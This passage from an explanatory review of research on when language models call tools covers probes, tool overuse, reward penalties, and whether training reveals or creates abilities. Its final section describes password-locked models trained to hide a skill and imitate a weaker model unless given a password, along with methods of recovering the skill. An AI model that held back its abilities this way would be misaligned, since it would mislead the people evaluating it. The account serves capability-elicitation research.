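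A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Showing that models know they need a tool but don't act on it therefore requires evidence that this information is available to whatever part of the model makes the decision, but the necessity probe provides only a correlation.

### Asking the models

Cheng and colleagues also asked their four models, before they answered each question, whether a tool was necessary ("yes" or "no"). The replies were much less accurate than the probes. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B's reply was "no" for every factual question. But on arithmetic, the models' tool use mostly matched their replies. For three of the four, the two differed on fewer than 6% of the problems.

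So the probes suggest that these models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it, while the same models' own answers suggest that they don't know but do act on what they say. Asking a model whether it needs a tool also changes the behaviour that researchers want to explain. Qwen3-8B changed its decision about the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems when it had to answer "yes" or "no" first.

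The way researchers ask matters too. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports a test in which Qwen3-4B was asked whether it could manage without tools. The probability it gave to "No", rather than the word it wrote, was used to decide when to call them. This method reached 87.1% accuracy with about 0.76 calls per task, compared with 90.4% accuracy for the probe. For this model at least, most of the useful information is available without a probe.

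Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at this, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

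In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. The models' decisions made sense given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

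These results suggest that models err because they misjudge their own abilities, whereas Cheng and colleagues conclude that models fail to act on what they know. The disagreement comes partly from the methods. Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate alongside each decision, and a model that has just given a number may stick to it, as Qwen3-8B stuck to its "yes" or "no". In ordinary use, nobody asks for the estimate. Deciding whether to take on a task is also different from deciding how to do it.

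Barkan and colleagues also ran ten models on long software tasks, asking for a new estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned before acting were no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also finds systematic overconfidence on multi-step tasks. A model that grows more confident while failing is unlikely to stop and look for a better method.

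*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark that compared 18 models with 36 people. The best model slightly beat the human groups overall, but most models did much worse than people on metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and self-awareness. In one part of the test, the model answers a hard question and then says whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. The score counts right answers followed by "yes" and wrong answers followed by "no". A model that always says "yes" would therefore get a score equal to its accuracy, so an accurate model could score well without self-knowledge. This part also involves no tools.

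### Larger and newer models

Most of the probing results come from small open models, because outsiders can't read the hidden states of GPT, Claude or Gemini. They can still compare those models' statements with their behaviour. *From Knowing to Acting* does this for 18 models. Each model lists the tools a task requires without carrying it out, and separately carries out the same task with a free choice of tools.

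The benchmark includes 398 tasks, such as translation and summarisation, that its creators judged a model could do without tools. The table shows how often each model agreed, and how often it called a tool anyway. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Judged that no tool was needed | Called a tool on those tasks | Called a tool on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
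| GPT-5 | 94% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 61% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 45% | 94% | 85% |

The models' judgement about whether they needed a tool had little effect on whether they called one. GPT-5.5 called a tool on about two thirds of the tasks whether or not it had said that one was needed. For GPT-5, the last column rests on only 23 tasks. These results are better evidence of a knowing-doing gap than the orthogonal probes, because they compare two things the models did, saying whether a tool was needed and calling one.

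This may not be a fault, though, because a model given a translation tool and a translation request could reasonably assume that the user wants it to use the tool. The label "no tool needed" is also the same for every model, and it may sometimes be wrong. GPT-5 called tools least often of the four models but passed only 61% of these tasks, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Either some of the tasks were harder without tools than the label implies, or GPT-4.1, which graded the answers, marked down those produced without a tool.

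The models nearly always recognised when a task required tools, such as one needing live data. Of the 310 tasks that did, GPT-5.5 classified 96% correctly and used exactly the right tools on 90%. GPT-5 classified 93% correctly but used the right tools on only 77%. Frontier models can therefore fail to use a tool after classifying it as necessary, but they much more often call one after classifying it as unnecessary.

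Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with web search on their 500 descriptions. It scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when forced to search every time. When it chose for itself, it searched on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85, no better than never searching. Choosing the better of the answers with and without search for every question would have given 0.94, but that is too high a target because it relies on hindsight and the answers vary by chance.

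Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models a Python interpreter and a set of school-level maths problems. They classed a problem as easy for a model if it solved the problem in at least four of eight attempts without the interpreter, and as hard otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro called the interpreter almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones, an average of 0.86 and 0.88 times per problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls on easy problems and 0.20 on hard ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer calls on hard problems than on easy ones, 0.33 compared with 0.44, although the interpreter raised its accuracy on the hard ones from 23% to 69%.

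Access to the interpreter also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on its easy problems from 98% to 86%. A small drop is expected when researchers retest a model on problems they picked because it had just done well on them, but that can hardly account for 12 points. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these studies, and later models may be better at choosing when to use a tool.

### Why models call tools they don't need

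Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for tool overuse. One is that models underestimate what they know. To test this, the team estimated success rates from 1,024 unaided attempts at each problem and compared them with the number of tool calls. The number of calls didn't fall as the success rate rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved unaided more than 90% of the time, but often made none on problems it solved unaided less than 20% of the time.

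This inference has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o was overconfident, because a model's tool calls don't reveal its estimate of its own ability. For example, GPT-5.5 often called a tool after correctly judging that it didn't need one.

The other explanation is the way developers train models to use tools. They often reward a model only for getting the final answer right, with no penalty for calling a tool. Under the decision rule for tool calls, a call without a penalty is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of success at all. A model trained this way could correctly predict that it can answer unaided and still call the tool. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with such a reward, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

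This can't be the full explanation, because a reward for right answers should discourage calls that make answers worse, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro on easy problems. This explanation also doesn't easily explain why leading models called a tool about 20% of the time in a test where none of the available tools was relevant. Some models may have learned to call a tool by default when tools are present.

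Still, the reward affects how often models call tools. When Zeng and colleagues subtracted a small amount from the reward for each call during further training, two models made over 60% fewer calls, and their average accuracy changed by only about one percentage point.

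## How does training teach a model to choose tools?

To learn when to call a tool, a model needs a way to separate useful calls from useless ones. People could mark by hand where calls belong, but a call that helps a person may not help the model. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore used the model's own predictions to select the calls.

### Calls that make text easier to predict

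The Toolformer team worked with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web pages. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. Training had four steps:

1. GPT-J reads a passage, along with a few examples of tool calls, and proposes calls of its own. If the passage says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, GPT-J might propose `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before "29%".
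2. A program runs each call and gets the result, here 0.29.
3. A filter keeps the call only if the result makes the next few tokens easier for GPT-J to predict.
4. GPT-J trains on the passages with the surviving calls in place, and so learns to produce calls at similar points in new text.

The filter uses the model's *loss*, which is −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of that token, and it grows as the token becomes more surprising. Schick and colleagues average the loss over the next five tokens, with more weight on the nearest, and keep a call if

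*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*.

*L*⁺ is the loss when the model is given the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with the call but no result. Including the call without its result keeps any hint in the call's wording from being counted as a benefit of the tool. The threshold *τ* is 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, and 1.0 for the other tools.

Suppose, to keep the sums short, that only the token "29" counts:

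| Probability of "29" without the result | Probability with the result | *L*⁻ | *L*⁺ | Difference | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 2.89 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.31 | No |

In the second row, the model could nearly work out the percentage itself, so the filter discards the call, even though the calculator is just as accurate as before. Since *L*⁺ can't fall below zero, a call can pass only if *L*⁻ is at least 0.5, which means the model gave "29" a probability of about 0.61 or less. The filter therefore keeps calls where this particular model is weak, and it would keep fewer for a model that was better at percentages.

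The filter scores tool calls by how much they improve prediction, so an unhelpful call can still score well. On a web page that invited readers to "catch this fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned an entry about a pop single called "Fast Train". The entry was irrelevant but still lowered the loss by 0.92, just short of the threshold. The method is also inefficient, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

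The trained model did use tools unprompted. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, it got 40.4% right, compared with 7.5% for the original GPT-J and 14.0% for the far larger GPT-3. But Schick and colleagues had made tool calls more likely by starting one whenever the token that opens a call was among the ten most likely next tokens. With this rule, the model called a tool for nearly every question.

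Without the push, the model was more selective. On T-REx, a set of factual statements to complete, it called a tool for 40.3% of the items. It got 44.3% of the others right, compared with 34.9% of the whole set when tools were switched off, so it was mostly calling for items it would have got wrong, which shows some ability to recognise its limits. On another set, WebQuestions, it called for only 8.5% of the questions, and the difference in accuracy was one percentage point. The model called tools far too rarely on both sets, which lowered its accuracy from 53.5% with the push to 47.8% on T-REx, and from 26.3% to 19.3% on WebQuestions.

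Training also changed the weaknesses the filter had relied on. With its tools switched off, the trained model solved 14.8% of the ASDiv problems, about twice GPT-J's score. Schick and colleagues suspect it learned some arithmetic from the many tool calls and results in its training text.

### Rewarding only the answer

Most newer work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a common version, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt gets a score:

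(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with positive scores and lowers the probability of tokens in attempts with negative scores, including the tokens that make up tool calls. If attempts in which the model runs code are correct more often, the model will learn to write more code, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

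Mai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent RL Scaling Law*, trained base versions of Qwen2.5, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They gave the models a Python interpreter, no examples of how to use it, and a reward based on the final answer. The share of responses containing code fell at first, probably because the early code was poor, and then rose. By the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter model used code in 89% of its responses on three sets of maths problems.

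That model averaged 52.3% on the three sets, compared with 39.1% for SimpleRL-Zero, a model of the same size trained without tools. But SimpleRL-Zero started from a different version of Qwen. Mai and colleagues also give a closer comparison, with a model trained by the same algorithm on the same problems but without an interpreter. Over seven sets, the model with the interpreter averaged 31.0% and the one without averaged 18.9%. The gain came from the hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, the model with the interpreter solved 15 of the 30 problems and the other solved 5. On the easier MATH500, the model with the interpreter scored two percentage points lower. Another 7-billion-parameter model, trained without the interpreter and given it only for the test, hardly used it and averaged 22.7%.

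Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, ran a similar experiment with base models from the Qwen2.5-Math family. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Over the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. The larger model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, about 14 points more than when it was trained with reinforcement learning but no interpreter. They prompted the model to combine its reasoning with programs, so this is not unprompted tool use. The prompt may also be why the share started as high as 40%.

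Li, Zou and Liu also saw the model write less code that failed or came too late to matter, and suggest that it was developing a form of metacognition. But a reward for right answers is enough to explain this, because broken code tends to go with wrong answers and the reward therefore discourages it whether or not the model can judge its own work. When they deducted an extra 0.5 for code that wouldn't run, performance didn't improve, perhaps because the model switched to writing very simple programs.

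Commercial developers use reinforcement learning for this too. When OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it said that it had trained them both to use tools and to "reason about when to use them" (OpenAI, 2025, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*). Fortune (2025) described the launch demonstration, in which o3 decided by itself to run Python on maths and coding problems. With Python available, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, but OpenAI warned against comparing this result with the scores of models without tools.

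The announcement doesn't describe the reward or give a figure for how often the models called a tool they didn't need. It is good evidence that OpenAI trained the models to decide when to use a tool, but much weaker evidence that they learned to do so well. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT. Even the much newer GPT-5.5 often calls tools after judging them unnecessary.

### Teaching a model to hold back

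Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for its answer can encourage it to overuse tools. Their trained models made more calls than their highest estimate of what a correct solution might take, and the smallest models learned to overuse tools fastest. But in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about images stayed at about one call per question when it was rewarded only for accuracy.

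One remedy for tool overuse is to train the model on examples of answering without tools when it can. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate of tool overuse as *α* × *β*, where *α* is the share of questions that a model can answer without tools and *β* is the share of those on which it calls one anyway. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rate was over 50%.

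SMART built a training set of questions that mix easy and hard parts. A question might involve both Tim Cook's role at Apple, which a model can remember, and Apple's latest chip, which it should look up. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which steps needed a tool and explained why. SMART then trained five Llama and Mistral models to imitate GPT-4o's output. On average, the models made 24% fewer tool calls and their performance rose by 37%.

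That second figure is a relative gain, and much of it comes from tasks in which the model had to ask the user to clarify a vague request. In maths, Llama-3.1-8B halved its tool calls and gained about two percentage points over its best untrained score, while Mistral-Small lost six points.

The other remedy is to put a price on calls, which builds the decision rule for tool calls into training. With *p* and *t* again as the chances of being right without and with the tool, a reward of 1 for a right answer and a charge of *λ* per call, the average rewards are

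direct answer: *p*

one call: *t* − *λ*

so calling pays only when *p* is below *t* − *λ*. With *t* = 0.98, a charge of 0.05 puts that point at 0.93, as in the earlier example, and a charge of 0.30 moves it to 0.68. A model that is right 80% of the time unaided should therefore call under the small charge and answer directly under the large one, although neither the model nor the tool is any different.

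The developer fixes the penalty *λ* during training, before anyone knows how much a particular user will value a tool call or a right answer. A penalty that suits homework questions could lead the model to skip the calculator when a nurse asks about a dose.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, used a reward based on both the correctness of the answer and the number of tool calls. According to the abstract, the method cut tool calls by up to 73.1% at comparable accuracy. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, object that *OTC* penalises calls on every kind of question, so a penalty large enough to stop needless calls on easy problems may also stop useful ones on hard problems. That is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They cite a 14.2% relative drop on the 2025 AIME, from 23.3% to 20.0%, which is one problem out of 30.

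Their own method penalises tool calls only on easier questions, where more than a fifth of the attempts succeed. On those questions, only the correct attempts lose a little reward for their tool calls.

Even a tiny penalty for calling a tool can seriously disrupt training, because each attempt is scored relative to the others. Suppose that 15 attempts at a problem are right without a tool call and one is right with a call, which lowers its reward by 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards magnifies this difference, so the attempt with the call scores −√15, or about −3.9. It would have got the same score for a wrong answer. Fang and Sun therefore keep the effect of the penalty smaller than the effect of being right. In their tests, training without this limit became unstable after about 1,100 steps.

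With the limit in place, the results on maths were good. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model with one trained the same way but without the penalty.

| Problem set | Accuracy without charge | Accuracy with charge | Calls without charge | Calls with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.0% | 92.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% | 37.1% | 2.02 | 1.45 |
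| AIME 2025 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 2.01 | 1.57 |

The model almost stopped using Python on school problems and kept using it on competition problems, which is roughly what one would want. It also did better than the uncharged model on the 2024 AIME when neither could use tools. Part of the change may therefore be an improvement in *p* itself, rather than in the model's judgement about when to call. (Whether training adds abilities or only brings them out is a separate dispute.)

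Fang and Sun measure difficulty by how many attempts succeed when the tool is available, which doesn't show whether the model needed the tool. A nine-digit product that the model always gets right with Python and always gets wrong without it would count as easy. The limit on the penalty for tool calls should still protect the calls to Python in such cases.

*ToolVision* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model attempts each question 16 times without its image tools and also attempts it with them. The reward then favours calls only on questions where the tools clearly helped. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a method that needs less compute, in which GPT-5 Nano judges each call and the model is penalised for unnecessary ones. But the judge's criterion is whether "a competent model" would need the tool, which sets one standard for every model. *Synthesize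 and Reward* (2026) penalises calls only above a budget that grows with the complexity of the task, and gives full reward for making no call when none is appropriate.

### Self-knowledge or habit?

A model can call tools at the right times because it recognises its limits, or because the reward gave it a habit that happens to suit the test. In SMART, weaker models called tools less often than stronger ones on the same problems after training. If training had taught the models to recognise their limits, the weaker ones should have called tools more often. Mistral-7B got 17% of the maths questions right without tools and made 0.60 calls per question after training, while Llama-3.1-70B got 70% right without tools and made 0.94. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B was again weaker without tools and made 0.45 calls per question, while Llama-3.1-8B made 0.76.

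This is probably because all the models learned from the same labels, which came from GPT-4o rather than from the models' own mistakes. They learned which kinds of step usually need a tool. That is useful and may be enough for many applications, but it isn't knowledge of their own limits.

Experiments on image tools show even more plainly that training can make tool use a habit. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge part of a picture, and separated questions they could answer without the tool from those they couldn't. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call it much more often on both kinds of question, while reinforcement learning without the tool made it call less often on both. Both changes depended little on whether the model needed the tool. The newer Qwen3-VL already knew how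 to crop and zoom, and its behaviour was similar across all the rewards. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that pushing tool use to 100% brought only marginal gains in accuracy.

A model can keep its habit of using tools after training stops rewarding it for doing so. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* reports on a model that was rewarded first for using tools and then only for accuracy. After the switch, it still made three to five tool calls per question, while a model that had skipped the first stage made about one.

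Unfamiliar tasks should be a better test, since a habit tied to particular tasks ought to fail on them. SMART's models did make fewer tool calls on new sets of questions. On MINTQA, which asks about recent and obscure facts, Llama-3.1-8B went from 4.03 calls per question to 1.06, and its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%. Qian and colleagues call this nearly optimal, because each question needs at least one search. But a model that always searched once per question would make about as many calls. On GSM8K, where the model got 82% right without any tool, it still made 0.76 calls per question. These tests also used the same tools as training and familiar kinds of questions, on maths and facts.

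Fang and Sun tried their method on factual questions with a search engine. They trained a new model for this, so the experiment tests whether the method transfers, not whether a model's judgement does. Searches fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. Fang and Sun suggest that the training was too short and that factual questions need more outside help than maths does. Either could be true, and if the second is, the model was right to keep searching almost as often.

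Toolformer's choices on T-REx are better evidence of self-knowledge than any of this, and it may matter that its training calls came from the model's own failures. Even there, Schick and colleagues found that the decision to call a tool often depended on the exact wording of the input. A stricter test would give a trained model a tool it had never seen, for a weakness its training hadn't covered. For example, a model that had learned to use a calculator might get a letter counter and a mixture of words, some of which it can't count the letters of unaided. If it called the counter mainly for those words, the calls would be hard to explain as an old habit.

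Another approach is to skip training and tell the model how well it has done on similar questions. In *Self Knowledge-Tracing for Tool Use (SKT-Tool)*, Vigel, Cai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write practice questions for a model and mark its answers. They then gave the model each test question along with the five most similar practice questions and its results on them. Tool calls usually fell sharply, but accuracy didn't reliably improve. On 250 questions in several languages, GPT-3.5's calls fell from 137 to between 9 and 17, and its accuracy rose slightly. On algebra problems, it made fewer than half as many calls, but its accuracy fell from 57.6% to about 50% or lower. Vigel and colleagues attribute this drop in accuracy to misleading feedback from GPT-4o.

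## Does a prompt or a training run reveal an ability or create one?

A prompt can greatly raise a model's score without teaching it anything. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model that could follow instructions, on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% right when it had to answer at once. It got 78.7% right when they began its reply with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its reasoning, and then asked for the answer.

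The sentence contains no arithmetic and didn't change the network, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. It had lacked room to write out its working. Other results fit this explanation. Eight solved examples that gave only the answers raised the score to 33.8%, while two examples that included the working raised it to 84.8%. On two sets of easier problems, which need little working, the sentence made little difference.

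A big improvement doesn't always reveal a hidden ability, though. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same sentence raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues slightly reworded the request for an immediate answer, the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning. The original request had mostly produced answers in the wrong form, and 54% is not much better than tossing a coin. On MultiArith, the rewording had little effect.

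Small changes to the wording also mattered. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), text-davinci-002 scored 57.5% on MultiArith with "Let's think" and 82.0% with a longer sentence found by automatic search. Current reasoning models write out their steps by default, so these prompts are mainly of historical interest.

### Rules written as code

A more recent example comes from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the rules are blocks of text that the player can rearrange. "Wall is Stop" makes walls into obstacles, but "Wall is You" makes the wall the player's character. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, found that language models tend to go on treating walls as obstacles whatever the rules say. They measured this in 45 scenarios as

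Δ*P* = *P*(the move that follows from the rules) − *P*(the move that common sense suggests),

where both probabilities are for the model's next word. A negative value means that the model favours common sense over the rules.

When the prompt described the rules in ordinary language, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Llama-3-70B had a Δ*P* of −0.18, worse than the 8-billion-parameter version. When the prompt expressed the rules as code, Llama-3-70B's Δ*P* rose to +0.29, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The larger model could evidently follow a strange rule, but the everyday meaning of "wall" interfered when the prompt used ordinary language.

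Both prompts contained the rule, so the code didn't reveal the answer. But Xu and colleagues had translated the rule into code themselves, and working out what "Wall is You" changes in the game is part of understanding the rule. The result is good evidence that the model could apply the rule once someone had made it precise, but weaker evidence that it understood the rule in words.

Writing code also helped when models played whole levels, whether the rules were counterintuitive or ordinary. Llama-3-70B solved 3 of 45 levels with counterintuitive rules when it chose its moves directly, and 12 when it wrote a Python script to play. On levels with ordinary rules, it went from 7 to 24. Misleading associations can't explain the improvement on ordinary levels, so the script probably helped with planning too.

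Xu and colleagues also trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same map under contradictory rules, with the correct program for each. A separate search program then used the model's code to plan the moves. Together they solved 34 of the 45 counterintuitive levels, compared with 5 when the model wrote a script without this training. This result is much harder to describe as revealing an ability, because the examples taught the model how to write the game's rules as code, and the search program did the planning.

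### Three ways to tell

These cases suggest three tests for deciding whether a prompt or a training run revealed an ability or created it:

- *Information.* How much did the prompt or the training supply, compared with what the skill requires? Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give the example of translating French words. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is fair, but one that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the ability itself.
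- *Many attempts.* Does the untrained model ever succeed if it gets hundreds of tries? If so, training may only have made an existing solution more common.
- *Carry-over.* Does the improvement extend to tasks that the training didn't cover? A model can't have learned biology from examples of algebra, so if its biology improves too, the knowledge was probably there already.

The result of the information test depends on how we describe the skill. As with Model C, the instruction "use Python" contains no information about how to write the program, but it includes the decision to use one.

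### Counting the successes in many attempts

Researchers usually run the many-attempts test with a measure called *pass@k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. They take *n* samples from the model, count the number of correct ones, *c*, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* samples contains only wrong ones.

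If a model gets 5 of 100 samples right, its pass@1 is 5%. The chance that ten of those samples, drawn at random, are all wrong is C(95, 10) / C(100, 10), or about 58%, so its pass@10 is about 42%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@*k* at the same time. Imagine a test with two problems. The base model, meaning the model before this training, gets 5 of 100 samples right on each. The trained model gets 60 of 100 right on one problem and none on the other. Averaged over the two problems, their scores are:

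| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but the base model can reach more of the problems.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. The trained versions won when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them, in maths, coding and questions about images. These are Qwen2.5-7B's results on competition problems it had not trained on:

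| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, a trained version of the same model solved 19, and the base model solved all of those and four more. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but taught it no new ways of reasoning.

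They got a different result from *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both were given. The information test would predict this difference, because distillation gives the model complete solutions it might never have found, while a program that checks answers reports only whether an answer is right.

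The limit also follows from how this kind of training scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most need a new approach, but argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

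The training can also make a model lose solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems the base model solves only occasionally, where training commits the model to one kind of solution at the expense of others. The paper proposes a remedy to preserve these rare solutions and doesn't claim that it adds new ones.

### Longer training

One reply is that the earlier experiments were too short and too narrow. Researchers at NVIDIA made this argument for ProRL, a method that trains a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They reported that ProRL could expand the range of problems the model solved.

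Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on ProRL, tested this claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the base model and the ProRL model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never did, 39 of them outside maths, so the training did reach some new solutions. But that version also failed on 175 questions that the base model had solved, more than three times as many. In *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, NVIDIA reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of training steps and that performance sometimes began to fall.

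Even the 48 questions may not have been beyond the base model. If it solved a question once in 10,000 attempts on average, it would still have about a 90% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. The trained model might also have succeeded on the 175 losses with more attempts.

It is also debatable whether such rare successes count as a capability, which requires a model to succeed *reliably* under suitable conditions. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that the base model answered 12% of questions correctly in one attempt and the ProRL model 96%. Both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. A simple program can check a colouring, so asking the base model repeatedly until an answer passed would make it reliable too. Most questions put to a chatbot have no such checker, and a user with 2,048 different answers wouldn't know which to believe.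 For that user, the training created a reliable ability from something almost useless.

### Lucky guesses

A correct answer may also come from bad reasoning, which is a serious problem when a model gets many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly find it within 8,192. Wu, Xuan and colleagues report that with 8,192 attempts, the base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and a ProRL model solved 83.3%. Language models don't guess at random, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to be right by luck. The difference of three problems is therefore poor evidence that the base model could solve more of them by reasoning.

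*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up when only the answer had to be correct, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is especially useful because the base model can't have memorised those problems, which came out after its training data had been collected.

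A reward for right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning does so 20% of the time, and half of the attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.55. Sound attempts average 0.35 above that and unsound ones 0.35 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This works only if sound reasoning succeeds more often, and the improvement doesn't show that the sound reasoning was new to the model.

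Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. After leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved. This suggests luck isn't the whole explanation, but six problems are too few to settle much. Wen and colleagues covered far more solutions, but they relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

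Coding problems give better evidence than maths problems, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in both, which counts against guessing as a general explanation. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead over the base model on a newer set of coding problems. The results may well depend on the model, the training and the problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the question as debated.

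The carry-over test gives mixed results for these models too. The trained model that did so well on AIME did not improve on Minerva, a set with many physics problems and answers in freer forms. It had been trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

All this evidence leaves some doubt about what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues removed that doubt by training models to hide an ability. Each model learned to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding test, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write programs as badly as one with 1 billion when the password was missing. The researchers then tried to restore its full ability without the password.

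Training the locked model on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of its performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths. No model could learn to program from one example, so this result fits the information test well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, recovery took a few hundred examples. One likely reason is that a single-letter answer gives the model much less information than a page of code.

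When Greenblatt and colleagues locked both coding and maths, training on one also helped unlock the other, even if each had its own password. On MMLU, training on examples from one group of subjects usually helped with the rest, though the effect varied by subject.

The failures are just as informative, because the ability was definitely there:

- In one task, the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Good example explanations improved its answers but never brought them up to the level it reached with the password, probably because it found the examples hard to imitate.
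- Examples written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the ability, however many there were.
- Reinforcement learning worked well on coding but poorly on a hard set of maths problems. There the locked model imitated a model that was so bad at maths that it hardly ever produced a right answer to reward.
- Training on a subject that the researchers had not locked did little to unlock the others.

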